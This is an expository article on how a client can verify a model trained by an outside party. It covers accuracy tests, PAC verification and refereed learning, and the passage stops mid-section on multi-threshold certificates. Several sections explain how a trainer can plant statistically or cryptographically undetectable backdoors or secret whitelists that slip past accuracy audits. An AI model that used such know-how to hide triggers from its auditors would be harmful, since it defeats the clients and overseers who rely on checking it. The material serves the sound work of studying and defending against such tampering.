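# Verifying Outsourced Machine Learning Training: Accuracy Proofs and Undetectable Backdoors

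## What a client wants to know about a model someone else trained

In outsourced machine learning training, a client pays a trainer to produce a model. In the simplest case, the model is a classifier, a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". The trainer runs a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a large collection of labelled examples. Few organisations have enough data, hardware, energy and expertise to do this, so a small number of institutions train neural networks for everybody else, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

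The client gets a model and some assurances about it. Since about 2020, researchers in learning theory and cryptography have studied which of those assurances a client can check without trusting the trainer, and with much less data and computing power than the trainer has.

The standard example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A bank hires a company named Snoogle to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can count the classifier's mistakes on past applications it has kept back, which makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about accuracy. But Snoogle could build the classifier so that a slight, secret change to any application, perhaps in the last few digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. Ordinary applications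 would almost never contain the right digits, so the classifier would still do well on the bank's test. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to customers who want a loan they should not get.

### Three promises

Snoogle can promise the bank that the classifier is accurate, that Snoogle carried out the training they agreed on, and that the classifier contains no hidden behaviour. Even a strict check of one promise would not verify the others.

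A model can be accurate without having been trained as agreed. In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry dropped the company Naver Cloud from a state competition to build a national AI model. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, Naver had scored well on performance and usability, but the rules required training from newly initialised weights, and Naver had used vision encoders (the components that turn images into numbers) with weights that Alibaba had already trained. Good benchmark scores are no evidence against such reuse, since borrowed weights can work perfectly well. A panel of ten outside specialists also reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Critics of the decision replied that reusing such components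 is normal practice and makes systems more reliable. They may be right, but the rules required a particular training process, regardless of the quality of the resulting model.

Running the agreed training program doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives two ways Snoogle could run exactly the program it promised and still deliver a poor classifier. The data may be skewed, for example if most of the loan records come from one wealthy city. Or the program may get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small adjustment improves, although a far better setting exists elsewhere.

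The most surprising remaining gap is that a classifier can be accurate, and can come from running the agreed program on the agreed data, yet still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that anyone with a secret key can trigger by altering an input. Training programs use random numbers, for instance to choose initial weights. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes training methods for which a trainer can generate those numbers in a special way, do everything else honestly, and end up with a key to the finished model. If the bank demands proof that Snoogle ran the program but lets Snoogle supply the random numbers, Snoogle can plant a backdoor this way and still give a valid proof.

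A model can have hidden behaviour without a trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. The seller might have built in a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass, or might charge tax evaders for a harmless-looking edit that gets a fraudulent return through, such as writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Either scheme would barely affect the detector's measured accuracy. A whitelist of 100 names in a population of ten million can change it by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, if each person is equally likely to appear.

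### Loss, and the best model available

To make the promise of accuracy exact, learning theory starts from a data distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each pair of an input $x$ and a correct label $y$. For the bank, $D$ describes the people who apply for its loans and whether each loan would be a good one to grant. Nobody has a full description of $D$, so the bank can only draw samples from it by collecting real applications whose outcomes it knows.

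The bank cares about its own distribution, and Snoogle's data may come from a different one. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) describe the same worry among users of general-purpose models: the companies claim their data suits a wide range of settings, and a user who doubts this has to investigate alone.

The loss of a classifier $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a random example from the distribution:

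$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

A classifier that gets 15% of a bank's applicants wrong has loss 0.15. Whether that is good depends on what other classifiers the bank could have had. Shafer (2026), in the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can't tell whether to accept without a benchmark for that accuracy.

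The usual benchmark is a hypothesis class $H$, a set of models that the client fixes in advance, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. Write $L_D(H)$ for the lowest loss within the class (strictly, the infimum, since there may be no single best model). The client then wants a model $h$ with

$$L_D(h) \leq L_D(H) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall it will put up with. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a loan classifier with loss 0.15 passes if the best model in the class has loss 0.12 and fails if the best has loss 0.04.

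In the realizable setting, the client assumes that some model in the class makes no mistakes, so $L_D(H) = 0$ and the client only has to check the loss of the delivered model. This assumption fails for loans. Two applicants with the same age, income and address can ask for the same amount, and one repays while the other defaults, so no rule based on those facts predicts every outcome correctly. The agnostic setting drops the assumption and allows $L_D(H)$ to be anything. This case is realistic but harder, because the bank has to know something about every model in the class, including those Snoogle never showed it.

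The amount of data this takes depends on how rich the class is. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. A class shatters a set of inputs if its models can produce every possible pattern of labels on those inputs. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

Suppose the class contains only rules of the form "approve if income is at least $t$". It shatters a single applicant, because some threshold approves her and another refuses her. It can't shatter two, because no threshold approves an applicant who earns 30,000 and refuses one who earns 50,000, so $d = 1$. Now suppose each rule has a separate threshold for each of 200 postal districts. With one applicant from each district, the thresholds can produce all $2^{200}$ patterns. Any 201 applicants include two from the same district, and no rule can approve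 the one who earns less and refuse the other, so $d = 200$.

Valiant's framework of 1984, probably approximately correct or PAC learning, turns this into a sample count. To find a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner in the agnostic setting needs a number of random examples proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

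With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and natural logarithms, the expression comes to about 1,600 for the single threshold and about 81,000 for the 200 districts. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so only the ratio, about fifty, means much. In neural networks, $d$ grows with the number of weights. The bank hoped to avoid this burden by hiring Snoogle, so a check as demanding as the training would defeat the purpose.

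### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof lets a weak party, called the verifier, check a claim by questioning a strong one, called the prover. Here the client is the verifier and the trainer is the prover.

In a common classroom example, Alice is colour-blind, and a friend tells her that two balls that look identical to her are red and green. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, her friend always answers correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and the chance that he guesses right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince Alice of a difference she can't see. Her coin flips have to stay secret, or the friend could cheat.

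Two properties make this a proof. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover with high probability. Soundness means that a dishonest prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of getting a false claim accepted. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues applied the idea to learning and called it PAC verification. It is an interactive proof after which the client either rejects or holds a model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class.

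In older work on checking other people's computations, both sides know the input, and the dispute is over whether the prover computed the right output from it. Learning adds a difficulty because the bank and Snoogle have no shared input, and their dispute is about a distribution that the bank can only sample.

### Indistinguishability

Hidden behaviour calls for a different tool, a way of stating exactly that an inspector cannot tell two kinds of object apart. Let $P_n$ and $Q_n$ be two distributions, for instance of honest and of tampered models, where $n$ is a size parameter. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm $A$ that looks at a sample $Z$ and answers 0 or 1, the difference

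$$\left| \Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1] - \Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1] \right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most like a polynomial in $n$.

Pseudorandom numbers show how this can hold for very different distributions. A generator stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so an inspector with unlimited time could try every seed and almost always tell its output from truly random bits. But if the generator is good, no efficient inspector does noticeably better than a coin flip. Proving such claims nearly always requires assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Several of the backdoor results rely on the assumed hardness of lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points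 in many dimensions.

Statistical indistinguishability is a stronger notion that places no limit on the inspector's computing power. It requires the total variation distance between two distributions to be small. This distance is the largest difference any test can achieve between its probabilities of accepting a sample from each distribution.

### Two lines of work

Research on proofs of accuracy began with Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff, who circulated their paper in September 2020 and published it in January 2021. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer followed in 2023. In 2024, Matthias Caro and colleagues studied quantum learning, and Tom Gur and colleagues studied further classes of functions. Miranda Christ, Daniel Reichman and Shafer studied games in 2025. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) adapts the framework to the related question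 of how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Ngo and Kim's certificates are from 2026.

Work on provably undetectable backdoors began in 2022 with Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir. In 2024, Goldwasser, Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan studied defences, as did a separate group of Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu. Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Vafa published their construction in July 2026. Research on backdoors is closely related to research on accuracy proofs, and some of the same people have shown both what a client can verify and what it can't.

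### Who holds what

Results in both lines of work can reverse when one side gains or loses a resource, most obviously data. The bank has random samples, which are the applications it happened to receive. Snoogle has more samples and may also have queries, meaning it can choose an input and learn the correct label. Queries are hard to get in lending, because an invented applicant can't show whether they would repay a loan, but a chemistry company can synthesise a molecule of its choice and test whether it is toxic. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) also separates the client's cost of collecting an input from its cost of judging the model's output on that input. Judging can be the expensive part if experts have to do it by hand.

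PAC verification requires an honest trainer and the client to run in reasonable time, but soundness must hold even against a cheating trainer with unlimited computing power. The backdoor results instead assume that the client's computing power is limited. Bogdanov and colleagues say explicitly that their construction needs this assumption, because an exhaustive search would give anyone the same abilities as the trainer's key.

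How a bank can check Snoogle's work depends on whether it is buying only computing power or expertise as well. If Snoogle only rents out machines, the bank can specify the program, the data and even the random numbers, and ask for evidence that Snoogle used them. But a bank that is also paying for Snoogle's knowledge of how to build a classifier has no program of its own to check the training against. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe this case as considerably harder and leave it for future work.

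Randomness also matters, because a trainer can hide a backdoor in its own coin flips, though the client's secret coin flips can keep a trainer honest, as Alice's did her friend. If the trainer can plant a trigger only through the labels of the training examples, the trigger has no cryptographic secrecy. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as were used in training can reconstruct the rule behind it.

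## Testing the delivered model on fresh data

The easiest check is to run the model on examples the trainer has never seen, such as the past applications the bank has held back, and count its mistakes. The share of wrong answers is the measured loss, $\hat L$. How far $\hat L$ is likely to be from the true loss $L_D(h)$ depends on the number of examples.

### How many examples the test needs

Score each of the $m$ test examples 1 if the classifier mislabels it and 0 otherwise. If the examples are independent draws from $D$, each score is 1 with probability $L_D(h)$, and $\hat L$ is the average score. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average lands more than $t$ away from its expected value:

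$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat L - L_D(h)| > t\,\right] \leq 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

The client wants this chance to be at most some small $\delta$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, $t = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\ln 40 \approx 3.689$, and dividing by $0.0002$ gives about 18,400 examples. If the classifier gets 15% of them wrong, the bank can be 95% confident that the true loss is between 14% and 16%. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the count to only about 26,500, but halving the margin at 95% confidence quadruples it to about 74,000.

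The sample count in the formula does not depend on the model. It is the same for a single income threshold and for a network with a trillion weights, because the client is measuring one fixed function. A learner's sample count includes the VC dimension $d$ because the learner has to choose among all the functions in a class.

The function must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. If Snoogle had the test applications, it could store the right answers in a classifier that scores perfectly but is useless on new applicants. The bank can reuse one sample to test 100 models that were all finished beforehand if it divides $\delta$ by 100, which raises the required sample size to about 41,500. But if Snoogle sees its score, adjusts the classifier and resubmits it, a milder version of the first problem arises, because the new classifier depends on the sample and the formula no longer applies.

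### When the class contains a perfect model

In the realizable setting, where the best loss in the class is zero, this test is all the client needs, because the model only has to have a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. In the 2020 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, the client accepts the model if it mislabels at most a $0.9\varepsilon$ fraction of the test examples. With a sample big enough to measure the loss to within $0.1\varepsilon$, a model with loss up to $0.8\varepsilon$ passes and a model with loss above $\varepsilon$ fails, each with probability at least 9/10. This takes $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ examples, meaning at most a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$.

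Learning such a model from scratch takes $\Omega(d/\varepsilon)$ examples, meaning at least a constant times $d/\varepsilon$. Since $d$ can be arbitrarily large, testing can take arbitrarily fewer examples than learning, but it doesn't always take fewer. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the test needs about 60,000 examples, whereas $d/\varepsilon$ is only 4,000 for the loan rules with 200 district thresholds. For a class with $d$ equal to 100 million, $d/\varepsilon$ is two billion. So the test is worthwhile for rich classes, which are also the ones people are most likely to hire a trainer for.

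The client needs far fewer examples if it rejects the model after a single mistake. A model with loss above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so 60 examples are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 95% confidence. But this rule is harsh on honest trainers, because a model with a loss of 1%, well within the allowed 5%, makes at least one mistake in 60 examples about 45% of the time.

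### What a good score leaves open

Suppose Snoogle's trigger is a pattern of nine digits, spread over the ends of the income, the requested amount and other fields, and that ordinary applications contain it with probability one in a billion. The chance that the bank's sample of 18,400 applications contains the trigger is about 1 in 54,000. The bank would need three billion applications for a 95% chance of seeing it. A sample that large would contain about three applications with the trigger. If the classifier's loss is 15%, it would also contain about 450 million ordinary mistakes, and nothing would distinguish the three from those.

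The measured loss would still be correct, since the trigger can change the true loss by at most one billionth. But loss is an average over ordinary applicants, whereas the applications from Snoogle's paying customers all contain the trigger.

Uncommon groups cause a less extreme version of this problem. If 1% of applicants come from a particular region, the sample contains about 184 of them, and the same formula gives a margin of ten percentage points for the classifier's loss in that region. To reduce the margin to one point, the bank would need about 1.8 million random applications or a way to sample the region directly.

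The test also doesn't measure $L_D(H)$, the best loss in the class. A loss of 15% may be excellent or poor depending on that value, and more test data would only make the 15% estimate more precise. Establishing $L_D(H)$ requires the kind of proof that the next section covers.

A second offer is a partial substitute. If a rival company also trains a loan classifier, the bank can at least pick the better of the two and use each company to check the other.

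### Two trainers who check each other

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study a client who has two candidate models, $h_0$ and $h_1$, and can question two trainers. The paper assumes that at least one trainer is honest, but the client doesn't know which. The motivating example is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for one protein may involve synthesising it, purifying it and imaging it with an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to do this as rarely as possible.

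The client's choice should satisfy, with high probability,

$$L_D(h_{\text{chosen}}) \leq \alpha \cdot \min\{L_D(h_0), L_D(h_1)\} + \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is an additive slack, such as one percentage point, and $\alpha$ is a multiplicative slack, such as a factor of 1.1.

With additive slack alone ($\alpha = 1$), the client draws a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $1/\eta^2$ and asks both trainers for the true label of each one. If they agree, the label is right, because one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the client looks up the true label itself, which exposes the liar, and from then on it uses only the other trainer's answers. It then picks the model that makes fewer mistakes on these inputs. The client looks up at most one label, however many inputs it draws. With a single trainer, the protocol in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2020 paper needs the client to have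 about $1/\eta$ labelled examples of its own to use as hidden checks.

The more striking result has no additive slack at all. Suppose $h_0$ is wrong on one input in a billion and $h_1$ on slightly more than two in a billion. Random testing would take billions of labelled examples to find any mistakes, let alone compare them. But only the inputs on which the two models disagree matter for the comparison. Call this set $S$. With two possible labels, exactly one model is wrong at each point of $S$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that a random input lies in $S$ and that $h_0$ or $h_1$, respectively, is the wrong one. Let $c$ be the probability that both are wrong elsewhere. If the loss of $h_1$ is more than $1+\gamma$ times that of $h_0$, then

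$$b + c > (1+\gamma)(a + c), \quad\text{so}\quad b > (1+\gamma)a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a}{a+b} < \frac{1}{2+\gamma}.$$

In the example, $\gamma = 1$, so $h_0$ is the wrong one in fewer than a third of the disagreements. By Hoeffding's inequality, 54 random points from $S$ are enough to identify the better model with 95% confidence. In general, the number of points needed is proportional to $1 + 1/\gamma^2$, no matter how rare the disagreements are.

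The difficulty is drawing random points from a set the client could never find by itself. If inputs are strings of $n$ bits, there are $2^n$ of them. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol that lets the client learn the sum of any function over all $2^n$ inputs, such as the total probability of $S$:

1. One trainer states the total, together with the totals for the inputs that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. The client checks that the two parts add up.
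2. The other trainer points to a part whose stated total is false, if there is one.
3. The first trainer splits that part in two in the same way, and the process repeats.
4. After $n$ rounds a single input remains, and the client checks the stated value for it directly.

A trainer who lies about the total must lie about at least one of the two parts. An honest opponent can therefore trace the lie to a single input, where the client detects it. An honest trainer's claims pass every round, whatever the opponent does. The client runs the protocol twice, with the roles swapped the second time. For 100-bit inputs, each run takes 100 rounds to check a sum of about $10^{30}$ terms.

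To sample from $S$, the client treats its members as segments laid end to end on a line in a fixed order, each as long as its probability. The client picks a random point on the line, and the trainers name the input whose segment contains it. To check their answer, the client uses the sum protocol to find the total length of the segments before that one. It then asks for the true labels of the sampled inputs. Whenever the client would have to look something up, it can ask both trainers instead and investigate only their first disagreement, so the whole procedure needs at most one query to the ground truth, the models or the distribution.

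For losses that measure how far an answer is from the truth, the guarantee weakens from a factor of $1+\gamma$ to $3+\gamma$. Under such a loss, a single input might account for most of a model's loss, so the client samples inputs in proportion to their probability times the distance between the two models' answers. If the answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

None of this works if the trainers collude. Canetti and colleagues argue that competition makes honesty a reasonable assumption. As evidence, they cite an older protocol of the same kind, for checking computations, that is already in commercial use with competing providers. They don't prove that two self-interested trainers would be honest.

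Even this precision doesn't solve the bank's backdoor problem. If Snoogle's classifier has a loss of 0.15, the trigger raises that loss by a factor of at most 1.000000007. Detecting an increase that small would take more than $10^{16}$ sampled disagreements.

### What refereed learning requires

The client must be able to query the ground truth. Canetti and colleagues prove that a client who only receives random labelled examples needs at least a constant times $1/\eta$ of them, even with two trainers. In their proof, two models differ only on a single input of probability $\eta$, and the ground truth agrees with one of them. The dishonest trainer follows the honest protocol as though the truth agreed with the other. The client cannot tell which trainer is honest until that input appears in its sample.

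The client must also be able to look up the probability of any input under the distribution. If it can only draw samples, the same $1/\eta$ bound applies, by a similar argument that uses two distributions instead of two truths. The bank can't query invented applicants, and it has no table of how likely each application is. The high-precision protocol is better suited to a laboratory that chooses its own distribution of proteins and can test any of them.

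If the trainers can only run the two models on inputs of their choice, they may need on the order of $2^n$ runs. Suppose each model outputs 1 on a single secret input and 0 everywhere else, and the correct labels match one of the models. The trainers can't tell which model is correct until they try one of the secret inputs. This bound requires no unproven assumptions.

Having the models' full descriptions doesn't remove the problem. Canetti and colleagues show this with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula, built from clauses of at most three variables each, has an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause. They construct two models from any such formula. One outputs 1 when the formula holds and the first variable is true, and the other when the formula holds and the first variable is false. They then choose one model at random as the truth and run the refereed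 protocol.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the two models differ and only one has zero loss, so the protocol must pick the right one at least two-thirds of the time. If no assignment does, both models always output 0, and the protocol's choice matches the random choice only half the time. Repeating this a constant number of times distinguishes the two cases, so a fast refereed protocol would give a fast algorithm for 3SAT.

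Canetti and colleagues took this to mean that the trainers need exponential time, on the usual assumption that 3SAT does. New algorithms refuted that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The reduction still holds, since it ties the protocol's running time to the time 3SAT actually takes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues for relying instead on a conjecture from 1990, which the new algorithms do not refute. It implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c > 0$. Under the version of this conjecture that covers randomised algorithms, no general refereed protocol with purely multiplicative slack can run that fast either. This bound is slightly weaker than the earlier one but still far beyond polynomial time.

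The amount of computation needed in practice hasn't changed. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that an improved version of one of the new algorithms would overtake the best older ones on general formulas only beyond about $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables.

The bound applies to a protocol that must work for every pair of models, but some pairs are much easier. If each model depends on only $j$ of the $n$ input bits and the trainers know which ones, they can find all the disagreements by trying the $2^{2j}$ settings of those bits. This takes polynomial time when $j$ is around $\log n$.

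### Checking one trainer's own evaluation

Most clients have only one trainer to question. Couteau and colleagues show that this trainer can still do most of the evaluation work. They use interactive proofs of proximity, in which the verifier examines a small part of the evidence and is required to reject only claims that are far from true.

Suppose a company claims that 3% of its chatbot's answers are harmful, and that specialists have to judge each answer by hand. An auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of 3%, and to reject it if the rate is more than five points off. The difference between these two limits, here $g = 0.04$, is the tolerance gap. A simple protocol has three steps:

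1. The auditor collects about 18,400 real conversations and sends them to the company, which returns a judgement on each one.
2. The auditor rejects if the average of these judgements is more than three points away from the claimed rate.
3. The auditor has its own specialists judge about 300 conversations, picked at random, and rejects if any of their judgements differs from the company's.

If the true rate is more than five points off, the rate in the sample is very probably more than four points off. To pass the second step, the company must then falsify more than 1% of its judgements. Each random check catches a false judgement with probability above 1%, so 300 checks miss them all less than 5% of the time. An unlucky sample adds at most another 5%, so a false claim gets through at most one time in ten. The auditor's specialists judge 300 answers instead of the thousands they would have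 to judge without the company's help.

In general, the number of evaluations the auditor needs falls from the order of $1/g^2$ to the order of $1/g$. But Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor still needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh conversations, however long it questions the company, as long as the rates in question aren't close to 0% or 100%. This is because a dishonest company can answer exactly as an honest one would if the population were slightly different, and only the auditor's own samples distinguish the two populations.

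Generated test data avoids this limit. If a public program produces test inputs from random numbers, the auditor only has to generate the inputs it checks, on the order of $1/g$. Any number of auditors can also share one test set. The company fixes its model before a lottery draw determines the random numbers, then evaluates the model once on the resulting test set. Each auditor can then check the company's claims with a few evaluations.

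The resulting certificate applies to the generated inputs and may not carry over to real ones. If the two distributions are at total variation distance $\tau$, an overall rate can shift by up to $\tau$. Rates within small groups can shift much more. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated data, a distance of 0.01 allows a shift of up to 20 percentage points. The protocols don't measure this distance, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the generator is realistic.

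Human judges also disagree, and the third step above would reject an honest company over a single difference. Couteau and colleagues give a version that tolerates disagreement as long as the gap $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides' specialists differ on 1% of answers, the gap must exceed two percentage points. The number of checks needed grows quickly as the gap approaches that limit.

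Many other properties reduce to rates of this kind, including accuracy, the difference in approval rates between two groups, and how often a small random change to an input alters the model's answer. This last rate is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because it averages over random changes, and a trigger is a specific change that random ones almost never hit. The protocols assume that the model stays fixed, so the guarantee does not cover a company that swaps its model after learning the test set. They certify the rate the company claims but do not compare it with the rate achieved by the best model in the class.

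## Asking for proof that no much better model exists

Suppose the bank has measured a loss of 0.14 for Snoogle's classifier, and Snoogle claims that no rule of the same kind does much better. The bank wants a proof of this claim and wants to check the proof with less data than training would take.

### What PAC verification requires

In Goldwasser and colleagues' 2020 definition, the client follows a procedure $V$ and an honest trainer follows a procedure $P$. Both draw examples and exchange messages, and at the end $V$ outputs either "reject" or a model $h$. A hypothesis class $H$ is PAC verifiable if there are procedures $V$ and $P$ that satisfy two conditions for every $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$ and every distribution $D$.

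Completeness concerns a client who deals with the honest trainer $P$:

$$\Pr\left[h \neq \text{reject} \ \text{ and } \ L_D(h) \leq L_D(H) + \varepsilon\right] \geq 1-\delta.$$

Soundness concerns a client who deals with any trainer $P'$ whatsoever:

$$\Pr\left[h \neq \text{reject} \ \text{ and } \ L_D(h) > L_D(H) + \varepsilon\right] \leq \delta.$$

The probabilities cover the random samples and the coin flips of both sides.

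A single $V$ must work for every distribution, since the bank has no full description of its own. The dishonest trainer $P'$ is quantified last, so it may be tailored to $D$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It can know the distribution of the bank's applicants exactly and have unlimited computing power, but it doesn't know the bank's coin flips or which applications the bank will draw.

Completeness is needed because a client who always rejects satisfies soundness. A client who ignores the trainer and learns a model alone satisfies both conditions, so a protocol is only interesting if the client does less work than learning alone would take. Soundness doesn't require the client to catch cheating, so the client may accept a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best even if Snoogle broke every rule of the protocol. Both conditions only concern loss, so a classifier with a rarely triggered backdoor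 can pass.

Goldwasser and colleagues also require double efficiency, which means that the sample counts and running times of both $V$ and $P$ grow at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and parameters of the class such as its VC dimension. Without this requirement on $P$, completeness might hold only for a trainer with more data or computing power than any company has. Some earlier work on proofs about distributions assumed an honest prover who knows the whole distribution. Learning the whole distribution from samples would take a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100-bit inputs.

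A relaxed version of the definition replaces the target $L_D(H) + \varepsilon$ with $\alpha \cdot L_D(H) + \varepsilon$ in both conditions, for some factor $\alpha \geq 1$. If $\alpha = 2$ and the best loss $L_D(H)$ is 0.07, the client may get a model whose loss is $0.14 + \varepsilon$.

### A floor under the whole class

Testing on fresh data gives the client $L_D(h)$, but the best loss in the class, $L_D(H)$, is harder to bound from below. Snoogle can show that the best loss is at most 0.12 by producing one model with that loss, but showing that it is at least 0.12 requires proving that no model in the class does better, and there may be infinitely many models.

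The bank could estimate the losses of all the models from one large sample, but this takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, as many as learning a model does. So Snoogle has to supply a reason why every model does badly, in a form that the bank can check against a small sample. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a certificate of loss. Snoogle sends a model, a number $\tilde\ell$ and a certificate. If the bank can confirm that the model's loss is at most $\tilde\ell$ and that no model in the class has a loss below $\tilde\ell - \varepsilon$, it can safely accept the model.

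### A certificate for one threshold

Take the rules of the form "approve if income is at least $t$". Label an applicant 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would default. Snoogle names two incomes, $a = 30{,}000$ and $b = 40{,}000$, and makes two claims:

- 12% of all applicants earn less than 30,000 and would repay. They form the left region, $A$.
- 12% of all applicants earn 40,000 or more and would default. They form the right region, $B$.

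If the threshold $t$ is 30,000 or more, the rule refuses everyone in $A$, and all of them would have repaid. If $t$ is below 30,000, the rule approves everyone in $B$, and all of them will default. Every rule therefore gets at least one whole region wrong, so no rule has a loss below 0.12. The argument holds whenever $a \leq b$, regardless of the applicants outside the two regions.

After Snoogle has committed to the model and the certificate, the bank checks the claims by drawing fresh applications with known outcomes. It computes the share that falls in $A$, the share that falls in $B$ and the share that the model mislabels. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,900 applications are enough to estimate all three shares to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

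Suppose the two shares come out at 0.12 and the model's measured loss is 0.14. Then the model's true loss is at most 0.15 and every rule in the class has a loss of at least 0.11, so the model's loss is within 0.04 of the best rule's. A bank that set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ accepts the model, but one that wants $\varepsilon = 0.03$ needs margins of 0.005 and about 96,000 applications.

The bank can also conclude from these two regions that income is a poor guide to repayment among its applicants. Any threshold between 30,000 and 40,000 gets both regions wrong and has a loss of at least 0.24, so Snoogle's rule must have its threshold elsewhere. The rule might approve almost everyone and be wrong about the 12% in $B$ and another 2% of applicants.

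### Where the factor of two comes from

An honest trainer can't always find regions this heavy. As a point $s$ moves from left to right along the income scale, the weight of the applicants below $s$ who would repay rises from zero, and the weight of those at or above $s$ who would default falls to zero. At some point the two weights equal the same value $w$, and the trainer can use that point as both $a$ and $b$. The rule with threshold $s$ makes exactly these two kinds of mistake, so its loss is $2w$. The best loss $L_D(H)$ is therefore at most $2w$, and the certificate establishes a floor of at least half the best loss.

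The certified floor is sometimes only half the lowest achievable loss. If the best rule has a loss of 0.14, with 0.07 on each side of its threshold, no pair of regions can support a floor above 0.07. If Snoogle delivered this rule, a bank that required a floor near 0.14 would reject it. To avoid rejecting honest trainers, the bank must accept any model whose loss is at most about twice the certified floor, which gives PAC verification with $\alpha = 2$.

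That guarantee is weak when the best loss is high. If the best loss is 0.25, twice that is 0.5, which a coin flip achieves. The guarantee is much stronger for classes that fit the data well.

(Real incomes come in whole numbers, so many applicants may sit exactly at $s$. Goldwasser and colleagues handle this by letting the certificate count a stated fraction of the applicants at a boundary.)

For a single threshold, this saves no data, because the VC dimension is 1 and checking the certificate takes about as many examples as finding a good threshold from scratch. It does save data when a rule has many thresholds.

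### Many thresholds side by side

Let each of $d$ postal districts have its own income threshold, as in the earlier example with $d = 200$. Goldwasser and colleagues lay the districts' income scales end to end on a line and call the resulting class multi-thresholds. A certificate consists of $d$ smaller ones, one per district, each with a left region $A_i$, a right region $B_i$ and a claimed weight $\ell_i$ for both. Whatever threshold a rule uses in district $i$, it loses at least $\ell_i$ there. The losses add up across districts, so every rule in the class loses at least $\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_d$.

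Suppose Snoogle claims a floor of 0.10, spread evenly over the 200 districts. Each of the 400 regions then has a claimed weight of 0.0005. To measure one of these weights to within a tenth of its size, the bank needs about 100 applicants from that region, so it must draw about 200,000 applications. With 20,000 districts, it would need 20 million. The number of applications needed grows in proportion to $d$, as it does for learning, so the bank might as well train its own classifier.

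But the bank only needs to check whether Snoogle's list of the weights is right, which takes far less data than learning the weights.

For example, Snoogle could lie when one region in each district, chosen at random, actually has a weight of 0.001 and the other is empty. The left regions would still add up to about 0.10, and so would the right regions, so checking these totals wouldn't expose the lie. But the certificate would be worthless, because in every district some threshold gets the one occupied region right.

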